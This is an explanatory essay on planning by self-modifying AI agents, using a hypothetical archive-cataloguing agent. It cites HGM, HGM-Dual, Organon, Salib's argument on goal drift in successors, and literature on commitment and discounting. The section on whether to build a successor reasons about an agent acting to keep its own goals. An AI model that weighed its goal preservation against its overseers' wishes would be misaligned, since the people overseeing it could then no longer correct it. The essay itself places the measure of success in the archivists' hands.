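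In the main comparison, all three systems started with the same agent and could run 800 tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM scored 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%. SICA scored 50.0% and kept failing after using 45% of its budget. On Polyglot, HGM scored 30.5%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1% and SICA 25.4%.

The savings in computing time were clearer. HGM used 517 processor-hours on the first benchmark, against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot it used 347, against 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 572 for SICA. Part of the savings comes from creating and testing agents in parallel, not from choosing better ancestors.

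In a longer run with 8,000 tests, an agent based on GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The final agent also solved 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark that the system had not used during the search, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor, so the improvement was not just adaptation to the benchmark used in the search.

Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *HGM-Dual*, found that HGM did much worse outside coding, when they used it to improve agents that plan trips and shopping orders. After 4,000 test plans, the share of completely correct trips had risen from 25.0% to 30.4%, and the share of correct orders had stayed at 50.8%. Skill at coding was no longer the skill the system was trying to improve. Of the 67 changes HGM proposed for the shopping agent, 41.8% addressed a combination of problems that another change had already addressed,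 and 19.4% addressed a type of error that the parent agent had never made.

HGM-Dual gives the program that edits the agents a record of what each ancestor changed and the results. In a trip-planning comparison, this record raised the share of changes that improved on the parent from 31.3% to 41.0%. HGM-Dual also produces three children at a time, two of them aimed at the parent's most frequent errors. The full system reached 64.4% on trips and 66.7% on orders, while the best competing version of HGM, which Paul and colleagues had adapted to planning, reached 56.3% and 60.8%. More searching did not always help, since HGM-Dual's score on orders had been higher, at 70.8%, after 1,000 plans.

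HGM-Dual keeps only the highest-scoring of the three children and discards the others before they can have descendants. If changes A and B were two of the three, it would discard B. It still uses CMP to choose which surviving agent to modify, so its choice of parent accounts for many future versions, while its choice of child accounts for only the next one. Its experiments show that a record of past changes is useful, but they don't test whether discarding lower-scoring children loses agents that would have had good descendants.

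### Agents that get only one try

These systems learn how productive a lineage is by growing part of it and testing the results, which an agent that must make one irreversible choice can't do. Wang and colleagues point out that Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine has a single life, in which every trial changes its situation and searching for proofs takes time it could use to earn reward. They prove that perfect knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, but their proof assumes much easier conditions, in which only the final agent counts, every test starts afresh, proofs use none of the fixed budget, and each modification uses one unit of it.

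The archive agent meets few of these conditions. It could let copies of A and B rewrite themselves several times on pages people have already transcribed. But if that worked, it could install the best descendant and would have no reason to spend 20 weeks as B. The choice between A and B is difficult only when later versions need experience that takes weeks of real work to collect, which a quick trial can't supply.

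### When an improvement damages later learning

The learner that kept switching to more complicated curves could lose the ability to learn reliably, even though each switch raised its immediate utility. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves exactly when this can happen.

They measure the capacity of a family of models by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples for which each possible labelling is matched by some model in the family. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three suitably placed points into any two groups but cannot do this for any set of four.

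By the theorem, the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if one fixed limit applies to the VC dimension of every family its changes could lead to. Some finite amount of data is then enough for all of those families. If there is no such limit, then however much data the agent has, it may move to a family flexible enough to have fitted those data whatever the labels were, and a good fit then provides no assurance about new pages.

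Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a change only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin and the new family stays below a capacity limit fixed before the agent sees those data. They suggest raising the limit in proportion to the square root of the amount of training data, so four times as many transcribed pages would allow twice the capacity. If the margin guarantees that each accepted change lowers the true error by at least 2 percentage points, an agent that starts at 30% error and can reach no lower than 10% under the limit can accept at most ten changes.

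In one of their numerical experiments, an agent without the limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with both checks, which is modest support for such a broad conclusion. The guarantee also covers the worst possible data, while large neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than this kind of theory recommends. The researchers answer that hundreds of successive changes add up to a risk that a single large model does not face. They also assume that all data come from one unchanging source, which would not be true of registers from different parishes and centuries.

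An agent can also lose the ability to learn by shrinking. The same paper describes a task that a learner can master on an ordinary computer but not after it moves to a machine with a small fixed memory. An archive agent that saved space by deleting its records of past mistakes might have a similar problem.

The theorem gives the agent a reason to care about more than the next version, but it doesn't require the agent to forecast far ahead. A fixed limit on capacity protects later versions even if the agent has no idea what they will be like.

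### Improvement that continues over generations

Line B improves steadily, but its versions do not get better at improving. By Sunehag's definition, a version shows positive recursive gain if it helps make its successor and the successor is better at the next round of improvement, either needing less work for a similar gain or getting a bigger gain from the same resources. Improvement is recursive if this continues from one generation to the next.

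Each improvement has to be measured from the version that made it. Otherwise, a successor might seem better at improving only because it started closer to a fixed target. If every rewrite takes the same work, line B does not qualify, because each version gains 4 points, as its parent did. A line that gained 4, then 5, then 6 points would qualify.

Such a line cannot rely only on reducing the work each improvement takes. If a version needs 100 steps of work to make a 4-point improvement, its descendants can reduce this at most 99 times, since each reduction saves at least one step and the work can't fall below one step. After that, the gains must get larger, which eventually becomes impossible on a test with a maximum score. Sunehag also separates human work from machine work. A new archive agent might need fewer hours from the archivists but more computing time for each improvement, so whether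 the line improves recursively can depend on which kind of work we count.

### A detailed plan for one version and an estimate for the rest

The agent doesn't have to choose between ignoring later versions and planning everything they will do. It can plan in detail up to the next rewrite and then estimate how good a position that plan leaves it in. If the next rewrite is k steps away, the value of a plan is

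u₁ + γu₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹uₖ + γᵏV(s)

where s is the agent's situation at the rewrite and V(s) is the estimated value of everything afterwards.

Michael Woodford's *Monetary Policy Analysis When Planning Horizons Are Finite* (2019) models households and businesses that work out the consequences of their decisions for a limited number of periods, then judge their position at the end by a rule learned from experience. Chess programs similarly search a few moves ahead and then score the resulting position.

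This makes the choice between A and B simpler. Without discounting, A earns 60 in the next version's term and B earns 54, so the agent only has to judge whether B would leave it in a position worth at least 6 points more. In the archive example, the remaining versions earn a total of 250 under A and 256 under B, a difference of exactly 6. The agent could estimate that difference reasonably well without deciding what any of those versions will do.

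A good estimate must include more than the current score, or it will always favour A. For the archive agent, it might include whether its program is easy to modify, whether it has photographed the registers and whether it can restore an older version. The estimate must not give full credit for unfinished work. If it counted photographs that the agent expected its successor to send as already sent, each version could leave the job to the next, as in the procrastination paradox.

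The difficulty is learning V. Woodford's planners average over situations they have met before, so they adjust slowly when conditions change. The archive agent has no previous rewrites to learn from at week 20 and only four at week 100. Even then, experience with changes like A might mislead it about B. If other agents were similar enough, the agent could borrow estimates from their lineages, as HGM does from other branches.

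Discounting also affects how much the estimate matters. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives little weight to anything after the next rewrite, so a mistake in V would hardly affect it, but the agent would also mostly ignore the benefits of B.

### The value of keeping options open

Part of V is the value of being able to decide later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. Claude Henry published *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* the same year. Both papers show that a planner that replaces unknown quantities with their averages, and ignores what it could learn by waiting, will make irreversible choices too readily.

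Suppose the archive agent can cut the bindings off a shelf of registers to scan them faster, which would save work worth 10. But bookbinders used to reinforce bindings with scraps of older manuscripts. There is a 20% chance that these bindings contain some, and if they do, cutting would do damage worth 40. The next version will be able to see inside the bindings without opening them, but by then the saving will be worth only 7.

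| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Cut now | 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 |
| Never cut | 0 |
| Commit now to cutting later | 7 − 0.2 × 40 = −1 |
| Wait, look inside, and cut only if there are no scraps | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 |

A planner that considered only the first three choices would cut now. Waiting is better because the next version can act on what it finds. Waiting helps only if the next version learns something useful, so it helps most when the agent expects its successor to understand much more than it does. The advantage disappears if the delay does irreversible harm, as with the mould on the water-damaged registers.

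By the same reasoning, keeping a copy of the original program can make B worth trying even when its chances are poor. Suppose B's later gains either appear at once or never appear. The agent tries B for one version. If the next version gains nothing, the agent restores the original program and makes change A, one version late. With an even chance of gains and the option to go back, B leads in expectation from the third further version instead of the seventh. With one chance in four, it leads from the fourth instead of never.

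However, the agent must be able to tell whether B has failed. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a general-purpose test, it would need about 13,000 paired tests to confirm a 4-point gain, with a 5% chance of error and a 90% chance of detecting the gain. With only a few hundred transcribed pages, it might easily abandon B just as it began to work, or stay with it too long.

### Whether to build a successor at all

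Leaving an option to a successor helps an agent only if the successor uses it for the same purpose. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) questions the usual assumption that a capable agent will improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The improved version may have different goals, and it would then want to keep them. If the agent cannot check for this beforehand, it may do better not to build a successor.

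Salib says the argument applies to rewriting as well as building. In either case, a version that had lost the original goal would not want to restore it. An agent might predict such a change just before it happened and stop, but Salib doubts it could do so without understanding and closely monitoring the parts of itself that determine its goals.

How sure the agent needs to be depends on what it could lose. Suppose the archive agent expects a value of 5 if it never rewrites itself, 8 if its successor keeps the goal and 0 if it doesn't. It should rewrite itself if the chance of keeping the goal is above 62.5%. If a successor with the wrong goal would also destroy registers, making that outcome worth −20, the chance must be above 89%. If it takes five rewrites to reach the value of 8, and losing the goal at any of them gives 0, the chance of keeping the goal must be about 91% at each rewrite,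 even without the added damage. Uncertainty about a successor's goals is therefore a reason for caution, but not always enough reason to avoid building one.

One reply is that refusing to improve may be dangerous too. If the archivists would replace an agent that stopped improving with one that cared little about the registers, the value of refusing might be 1 instead of 5. The agent should then accept a single rewrite with only a 12.5% chance of keeping its goal, provided that failure does no further harm.

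Restraint by most agents might also make little difference. If 99 agents out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the hundredth may still build one because it doesn't care about the successor's goals or wrongly believes they will match its own. Salib's argument would then describe what a careful agent should do, but it wouldn't imply that successors will be rare.

The argument also assumes that the agent has lasting goals and considers how a rewrite might affect them. The coding agents in the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines rewrite themselves because their developers instruct them to, and nothing in the search requires them to weigh this risk. Salib acknowledged a related condition on the Lawfare podcast, saying that repeated self-improvement should be somewhat less dangerous if the ability to recognise its risks emerges first. An agent that became good at rewriting itself before it could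 recognise those risks would not have this reason to stop.

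## When to keep a plan and when to revise it as capabilities change

In week 1, the archive agent decides to enter every family name in one standard spelling. In week 65, its fourth version drops the rule and records each name as the clerk wrote it. It may have found that the standard spelling was merging two unrelated families whose names were spelled differently. Or its main goal may have become finishing more pages, and looking up standard spellings takes time.

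The first kind of change usually serves the original planner and the second may not, but both look the same in the catalogue. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the first version would have made the same change with the fourth version's information. The archivists could put this question to a saved copy of the first version if the copy can understand the fourth version's reasons. It could understand a reason such as two families having similar names, but could not judge one that depended on marks it cannot see.

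### Why a limited agent should not always reconsider

Even an agent that trusts its later versions' goals may have reason to limit how often they revise its plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that agents with limited time to think need plans that resist reconsideration. People can't weigh every option at every moment, so they settle some questions in advance. Someone who has decided to catch the ten o'clock train only has to work out how to reach the station, and can ignore an invitation for half past ten. Friends at the other end can rely on the arrival time. If the traveller kept reopening the decision, the plan would provide none of these benefits.

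Plans in Bratman's account are partial, so a traveller can choose a seat later. They can also change for a good enough reason, such as a strike. But deciding whether a reason is good enough also takes thought, so the agent needs habits or rules for when to reconsider a plan. Even a good habit will sometimes keep the agent on a plan it would have dropped after more thought.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, formalize this kind of commitment by stating when an agent may drop a goal. In the basic case, it may do so only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. This would be too strict for the spelling rule, because the fourth version could follow the rule indefinitely and might never be allowed to drop it. A looser form also lets the agent drop a goal when the reason for it no longer holds. If the first version had recorded that it chose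 standard spellings to help readers find their relatives, the fourth could drop the rule after discovering that standard spellings hide those relatives.

### Bold and cautious agents

Tileworld is a simulated grid in which a robot scores points by filling holes with tiles, while the holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes it as a tool for finding out which rules for controlling an agent's reasoning suit which environments. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Broadly, bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better relative to them as it changed faster.

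Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and earned more for matching tiles to the shapes of holes. A committed agent ignored new options that conflicted with its current plan unless they were important enough to trigger an override. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

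The advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. In a slow world, the agent has time to think about every option, so ignoring some of them saves little time. As changes become more frequent, thinking takes time that the agent needs for acting. In a very fast world, most tasks disappear before the agent can finish them, so it needs to notice good new ones.

Ten years after the original experiment, Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let planning take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one once the world ran about 28 times as fast as the agent. At that speed, a hole lasted only about 9 to 34 of the agent's steps on a grid 20 squares wide, so a bold agent would often be walking towards a hole that had disappeared. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance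 fell most because it planned again before every move. This may explain why Pollack's least committed agent, which always had to spend time reconsidering, never came out ahead.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It keeps going as long as

distance to its target < average distance to a square / expected number of new holes

where the new holes are those expected since it last made a plan. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and two holes have probably appeared. The agent continues if its target is 4 steps away, but thinks again if the target is 8 steps away. With free planning, this agent beat both others at every rate of change. With expensive planning, it scored about as well as the bold agent while making far fewer moves. However, its designers told it how often holes appear, and that rate never changed during a run.

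The adaptive agent also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, because more could happen while it was planning. A later archive agent that planned faster might therefore keep its plans longer.

In all these experiments, the world changes while the agent's abilities stay the same. A rewrite changes what the agent can do, so the archive agent has a reason to reconsider parts of its plan at week 20 even if nothing has happened in the storeroom.

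### When other people depend on the plan

Suppose the archive agent tells the archivists which registers to fetch, and they hire a van and book a conservator to match. Switching to a better timetable next week may then cause them more trouble than it saves the agent. Factories have the same problem, because they base their orders for parts on a master production schedule, which lists the finished products they will make and when. As *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* explains, a change in the size or timing of one order can spread to orders at other levels of production. Planners call this instability nervousness.

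A common remedy is to freeze the near part of the schedule. *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling* (Lin, Krajewski and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes how long a factory freezes its schedule from how often it replans. If the archive agent replans every two weeks and freezes the next eight weeks, six frozen weeks remain at each replanning, and the agent adds two more. The archivists therefore always know what to fetch at least six weeks ahead.

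The factory keeps spare stock to maintain this stability, since it can't adjust the frozen weeks when demand differs from the forecast. The archive agent would similarly need some spare time in each frozen week, though perhaps not much. In simulations in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. Freezing particular orders also worked better than freezing everything in a given period, which suggests that the archive agent should fix the delivery of certain registers and leave the rest of each week open.

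The evidence on how often to replan is less consistent. Lin and colleagues cite a simulation by Zhao and Lee in which less frequent replanning improved results. *Impact of forecast horizon on replanning frequencies* used a model based on a paint company and found, in preliminary results, that replanning every two months was cheapest with a three-month forecast, though the model assumed the company knew demand in advance. Lin and colleagues' own cost model covered eight combinations of product structure, cost of change and forecast error. The length of the freeze affected total cost, but the effect of replanning frequency depended on the situation. Even when changes were expensive, a long freeze with frequent replanning could be worthwhile, because the planner took in new information often without disturbing work that others had already started.

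The size of the forecast errors mattered less in this model than the cost of a change, the structure of the product and the time needed to make it. This finding may not apply to an agent with poor forecasts, because the model assumed that forecasts were right on average and that the factory's abilities stayed the same. In week 16, an eight-week freeze commits the archive agent to four weeks of work by a version that does not exist yet. This does little harm if the new version is faster, but leaves the archivists with an unreliable timetable if it is slower or has a fault.

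### Starting now or waiting for a faster version

A planner that expects to become more capable may do better to postpone some work. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out for astronomers with a fixed budget for one computer. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, as in the popular form of Moore's law. If a job would take N months on today's computer and the astronomers wait s months before buying one, they finish after

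s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. At the start, waiting one month saves about N/26 months of computing, because 18/ln 2 is about 26. Waiting therefore helps only if the job would take more than 26 months at today's speed. The best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the job takes another 26.

A job that would take 60 months on today's computers finishes soonest if it starts about 22 months from now. By then computers are 2.3 times as fast, so the job takes 26 months and finishes after 48 months, including the wait.

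This calculation assumes the astronomers must do the whole job on one computer. A self-modifying agent can usually hand unfinished work to its successor, which changes the answer.

| Plan for a job of 60 months at today's speed | Finished after |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep the same computer | 60 months |
| Wait 22 months, then start | 48 months |
| Start now and move the work to a new computer after 22 months | 38 months |
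| Start now and always use the latest computer | 31 months |

Gottbrath and colleagues consider only the first two plans. In the third, the agent works instead of waiting and finishes 22 of the 60 months' worth of work, leaving 38 for the faster computer. The last row is calculated as 26 × ln(1 + N/26), assuming that moving the work takes no time.

If a later version can take over work in progress, the agent has no reason to wait unless starting early has a drawback. Starting early might use up something the agent can't replace, take time from more urgent work, or leave the successor to redo everything. An archive agent whose first version misread half of a shelf, for example, would leave its successor little to build on. With the water-damaged registers, the limit is the agent's ability rather than its speed, and if the first version can't read them at all, starting early achieves nothing.

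Whether waiting saves time also depends on a forecast. If speed doubles every 36 months instead of 18, an astronomer who waits 22 months will finish the 60-month job in 61 months, including the wait, which is slightly later than by starting at once. If progress stops altogether, the total is 82 months. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. METR's doubling times for AI models can't be used in the formula, because they don't measure speed.

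The formula does avoid endless postponement. After 22 months, the 60-month job takes 26 months on the newest computer, and waiting longer stops helping once a job is that short. The astronomers will then want to start, as they had planned.

### When the later version wants something else

The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56) that a person can reject an earlier plan just because time has passed, without learning anything new or changing the rule by which they value the future. Laajaj (2012), in *Closing the Eyes on a Gloomy Future*, counts the paper among those that began a large literature on inconsistent preferences.

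Suppose the archive agent gives full weight to the current week and half weight to every later week. It is considering making a glossary of the clerks' abbreviations. Collecting examples would take 1 unit of work in week 1, checking them would take 6 in week 2, and the finished glossary would save 10 in week 3.

- In week 1, the whole project is worth −1 + ½(−6 + 10) = 1, so the agent wants to do it.
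- In week 2, finishing is worth −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, so the agent wants to stop.

In week 1, the agent gave the work in week 2 and the benefit in week 3 the same weight. In week 2, it counts the work twice as heavily as the benefit, though nothing about the glossary has changed. The result depends on how well the agent anticipates this change in weighting.

| Planner | What happens | Value as seen in week 1 |
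|---|---|---|
| Naive: expects to follow its plan | Starts, then gives up | −1 |
| Sophisticated: foresees that it would give up | Never starts | 0 |
| Binds itself, at a cost of 0.5 | Starts and finishes | 0.5 |

A sophisticated planner chooses the best plan that it will carry out. This keeps it from starting a glossary it won't finish, but it also goes without the benefits of a finished one. To get those benefits, it must make giving up impossible or attach a large penalty to it, like Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. People do this with savings accounts that don't allow withdrawals before a certain date.

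Exponential discounting avoids the conflict. Seen from week t, the weight of week 3 relative to week 2 is

γ^(3−t)/γ^(2−t) = γ

The current week, t, cancels out, so the comparison between the two weeks never changes. With γ = 0.9, the glossary is worth 1.7 in week 1, and finishing it is worth 3 in week 2. In general, the project's value in week 1 is −1 plus γ times its value in week 2, so a project worth starting is also worth finishing unless something unexpected happens.

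Other rules based only on delay fail because one more week of delay does not always multiply a reward's weight by the same factor. A planner can use other weights if it ties them to calendar dates. For instance, the archive agent could weight each week up to week 120 equally and ignore later weeks.

An agent that gives equal weight to every week in a moving window, and none to later weeks, can later act in ways it would now oppose. Suppose the window covers the next ten weeks. In week 1, the agent would borrow computing time and promise to repay twice as much in week 12. By week 5 the repayment is inside its window, so it gives up useful work to prepare for it. The agent in week 1 would have considered this a waste, and might even have tried to prevent it. Designers could create such an agent by accident if they cut off its calculations after ten weeks and gave it no estimate of what comes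 later.

An agent that can rewrite itself may find it easy to bind its later versions to a plan. In week 1, the agent with half weights could install a successor that always uses the first version's weights for each date. That successor would count weeks 2 and 3 equally and finish the glossary. Inconsistent discounting does not tile, because the agent has a motive to remove it from its later versions.

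However, a lock applies whether the agent has changed its mind or discovered something new. If the agent learns in week 2 that a printed glossary already exists, it should stop, but a lock meant to keep it from quitting out of impatience would make it finish. The first version could instead allow its successor to stop if the expected saving fell below 6 hours. Impatience would not affect that estimate, but the discovery would reduce it to almost nothing. This works only if the later version estimates the saving honestly or someone else can check it.

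Better prospects can also change how far ahead a planner looks, as well as what it plans. Laajaj studied 1,546 rural households in Mozambique and found that randomly chosen recipients of a farm subsidy or matched savings began planning two to three months further ahead, an increase of 30% to 50%. Laajaj suggests that poor people may avoid thinking about the future because it is distressing, an explanation that need not apply to a machine.

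### Keeping a plan without a lock

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent could carry out its plan simply because it had adopted it. He called this resolute choice. A resolute archive agent finishes the glossary without using a lock, so its plan is worth 1 as seen from week 1, compared with 0.5 for the agent that binds itself. It can still respond to news, because its plan can include what to do if a printed glossary turns up. The updateless agent that pays $10 after losing the coin toss is resolute in a similar way.

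Critics object that the agent has no reason to finish once week 2 arrives. By its present preferences, finishing is worth −1 and stopping is worth 0, and the work it did in week 1 is done either way. McClennen answers that agents who reason like this do predictably worse, because they must spend resources on locks or give up good plans. But this may show that it is useful to be the kind of agent who finishes without showing that finishing is the rational choice in week 2.

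A puzzle by Gregory Kavka (1983) sharpens the disagreement. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account before then. A resolute agent forms the intention and drinks. Bratman defends stable plans, but he thinks a rational agent would not drink, and so could not form the intention if it understood this. He proposes asking whether the agent will later be glad that it kept to its plan. The archive agent would be glad in week 3 to have the glossary, but someone who had drunk the toxin would have gained nothing by drinking it.

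Resolute choice is more useful against impatience than against a faulty rewrite, because it works only if the later version treats the earlier plan as its own. If a rewrite makes the archive agent care only about page counts, the new version has no reason to follow the old plan, unless the rewrite happens to leave its resoluteness intact.

### An agent that schedules its own revisions

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a present-day agent that decides how long to keep its methods before reviewing them. The agent, also called Organon, writes and improves programs for scientific and engineering problems. It can make up to 100 attempts per problem and repeatedly chooses how many, k, to make before its next review. Its methods stay fixed during those k attempts. It then examines the results and continues, changes its methods or stops.

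Organon can change nearly everything about how it works, including its memory, its tests and its procedure for revising itself, but it can't change the official scoring program or the budget. It keeps its records through every revision, so a later version can return to an earlier method without losing what it learned in the meantime.

Ahmed and colleagues ran Organon once on each of 21 tasks. It first revised its methods after a median of four attempts and made a median of 11 revisions per run. On 19 of the tasks, it averaged more attempts between reviews in the last third of the run than in the first. On one task, the average rose from 2 to 14. Organon therefore committed itself for longer as its methods settled, though it still made at least one revision before 80% of the searches that followed the first.

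In 12 of the 21 runs, Organon withdrew a change it had made earlier. In one run, it tried a language model recommended in its catalogue for difficult reasoning. After ten candidates, it had found no gain in quality and a batch took 45 minutes instead of 20, so it went back to the usual model. In another run, a faulty rule had been keeping the five weakest candidates and discarding the strongest. Organon corrected the rule and revived a discarded candidate, which it could do only because it had kept that candidate on file. The final winner descended from the revived candidate.

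Organon also became more conservative near the end of some runs. On one task, it stopped trying major redesigns when 14 or fewer attempts remained, reasoning that a redesign needs several follow-up attempts before it helps. The archive agent has a similar reason to avoid a new catalogue format in week 115, even if the format is better.

On ten programming-contest problems, Organon's average score was 20.5% higher than that of the best competing system. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of its improvement came after its first revision. But the first revision came so early that most attempts followed it anyway, so this second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that single runs can't show which revisions helped. Some may have done harm. On one task, the last 23 attempts didn't beat the best earlier score, and Organon attributed this to its own instruction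 to make larger changes.

These runs provide little evidence about changes of goals, since Organon did not control the scoring program. They do show that it is workable to let the agent revise its methods freely while the measure of success stays the same.

### What to fix and what to leave open

The archive agent could divide its own plan in a similar way.

| Part of the plan | Treatment | Reason |
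|---|---|---|
| What counts as a good catalogue | Fixed, unless the archivists change it | A version with altered goals could otherwise redefine success |
| Weight given to each week | Fixed by calendar date or exponential discounting | The agent won't change its mind just because time passes |
| Photographs, originals and old programs | Always kept | Later versions can correct or undo earlier work |
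| Entry numbers | Fixed once published | Readers and other archives will refer to them |
| Deliveries in the next eight weeks | Fixed, with stated exceptions | The archivists have already made arrangements |
| Page layout and spelling rules | Open at each rewrite, with the original reasons recorded | A better reader may see that a rule no longer serves its purpose |
| Order of later registers | Open at each replanning | Forecasts of damp and reading ability will improve |
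| Reading methods | Open, subject to testing | This is where a new version is most likely to be better |

The fixed parts of the plan are those needed to judge or correct later versions, and those that other people have already built on. Later versions would preserve a mistake in the measure of success, so the archivists, rather than the agent, should be able to change that measure.

Many decisions belong partly in both groups. If the agent keeps its entry numbers and photographs, it can redesign the pages around them with much less work. It can also set a date for a decision and leave the decision open. In week 1, for example, it could commit to reviewing the water-damaged registers at every rewrite and to having them all photographed by week 10, whatever it expects of later versions.

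Exceptions work best if the agent states them before it has a motive to use them. For example, it might reopen the timetable between rewrites only if its pace differs from the forecast by more than 25%, or if a register is in danger. It would then change the timetable right away for a burst pipe, but leave a small improvement to next week's schedule until the next rewrite.
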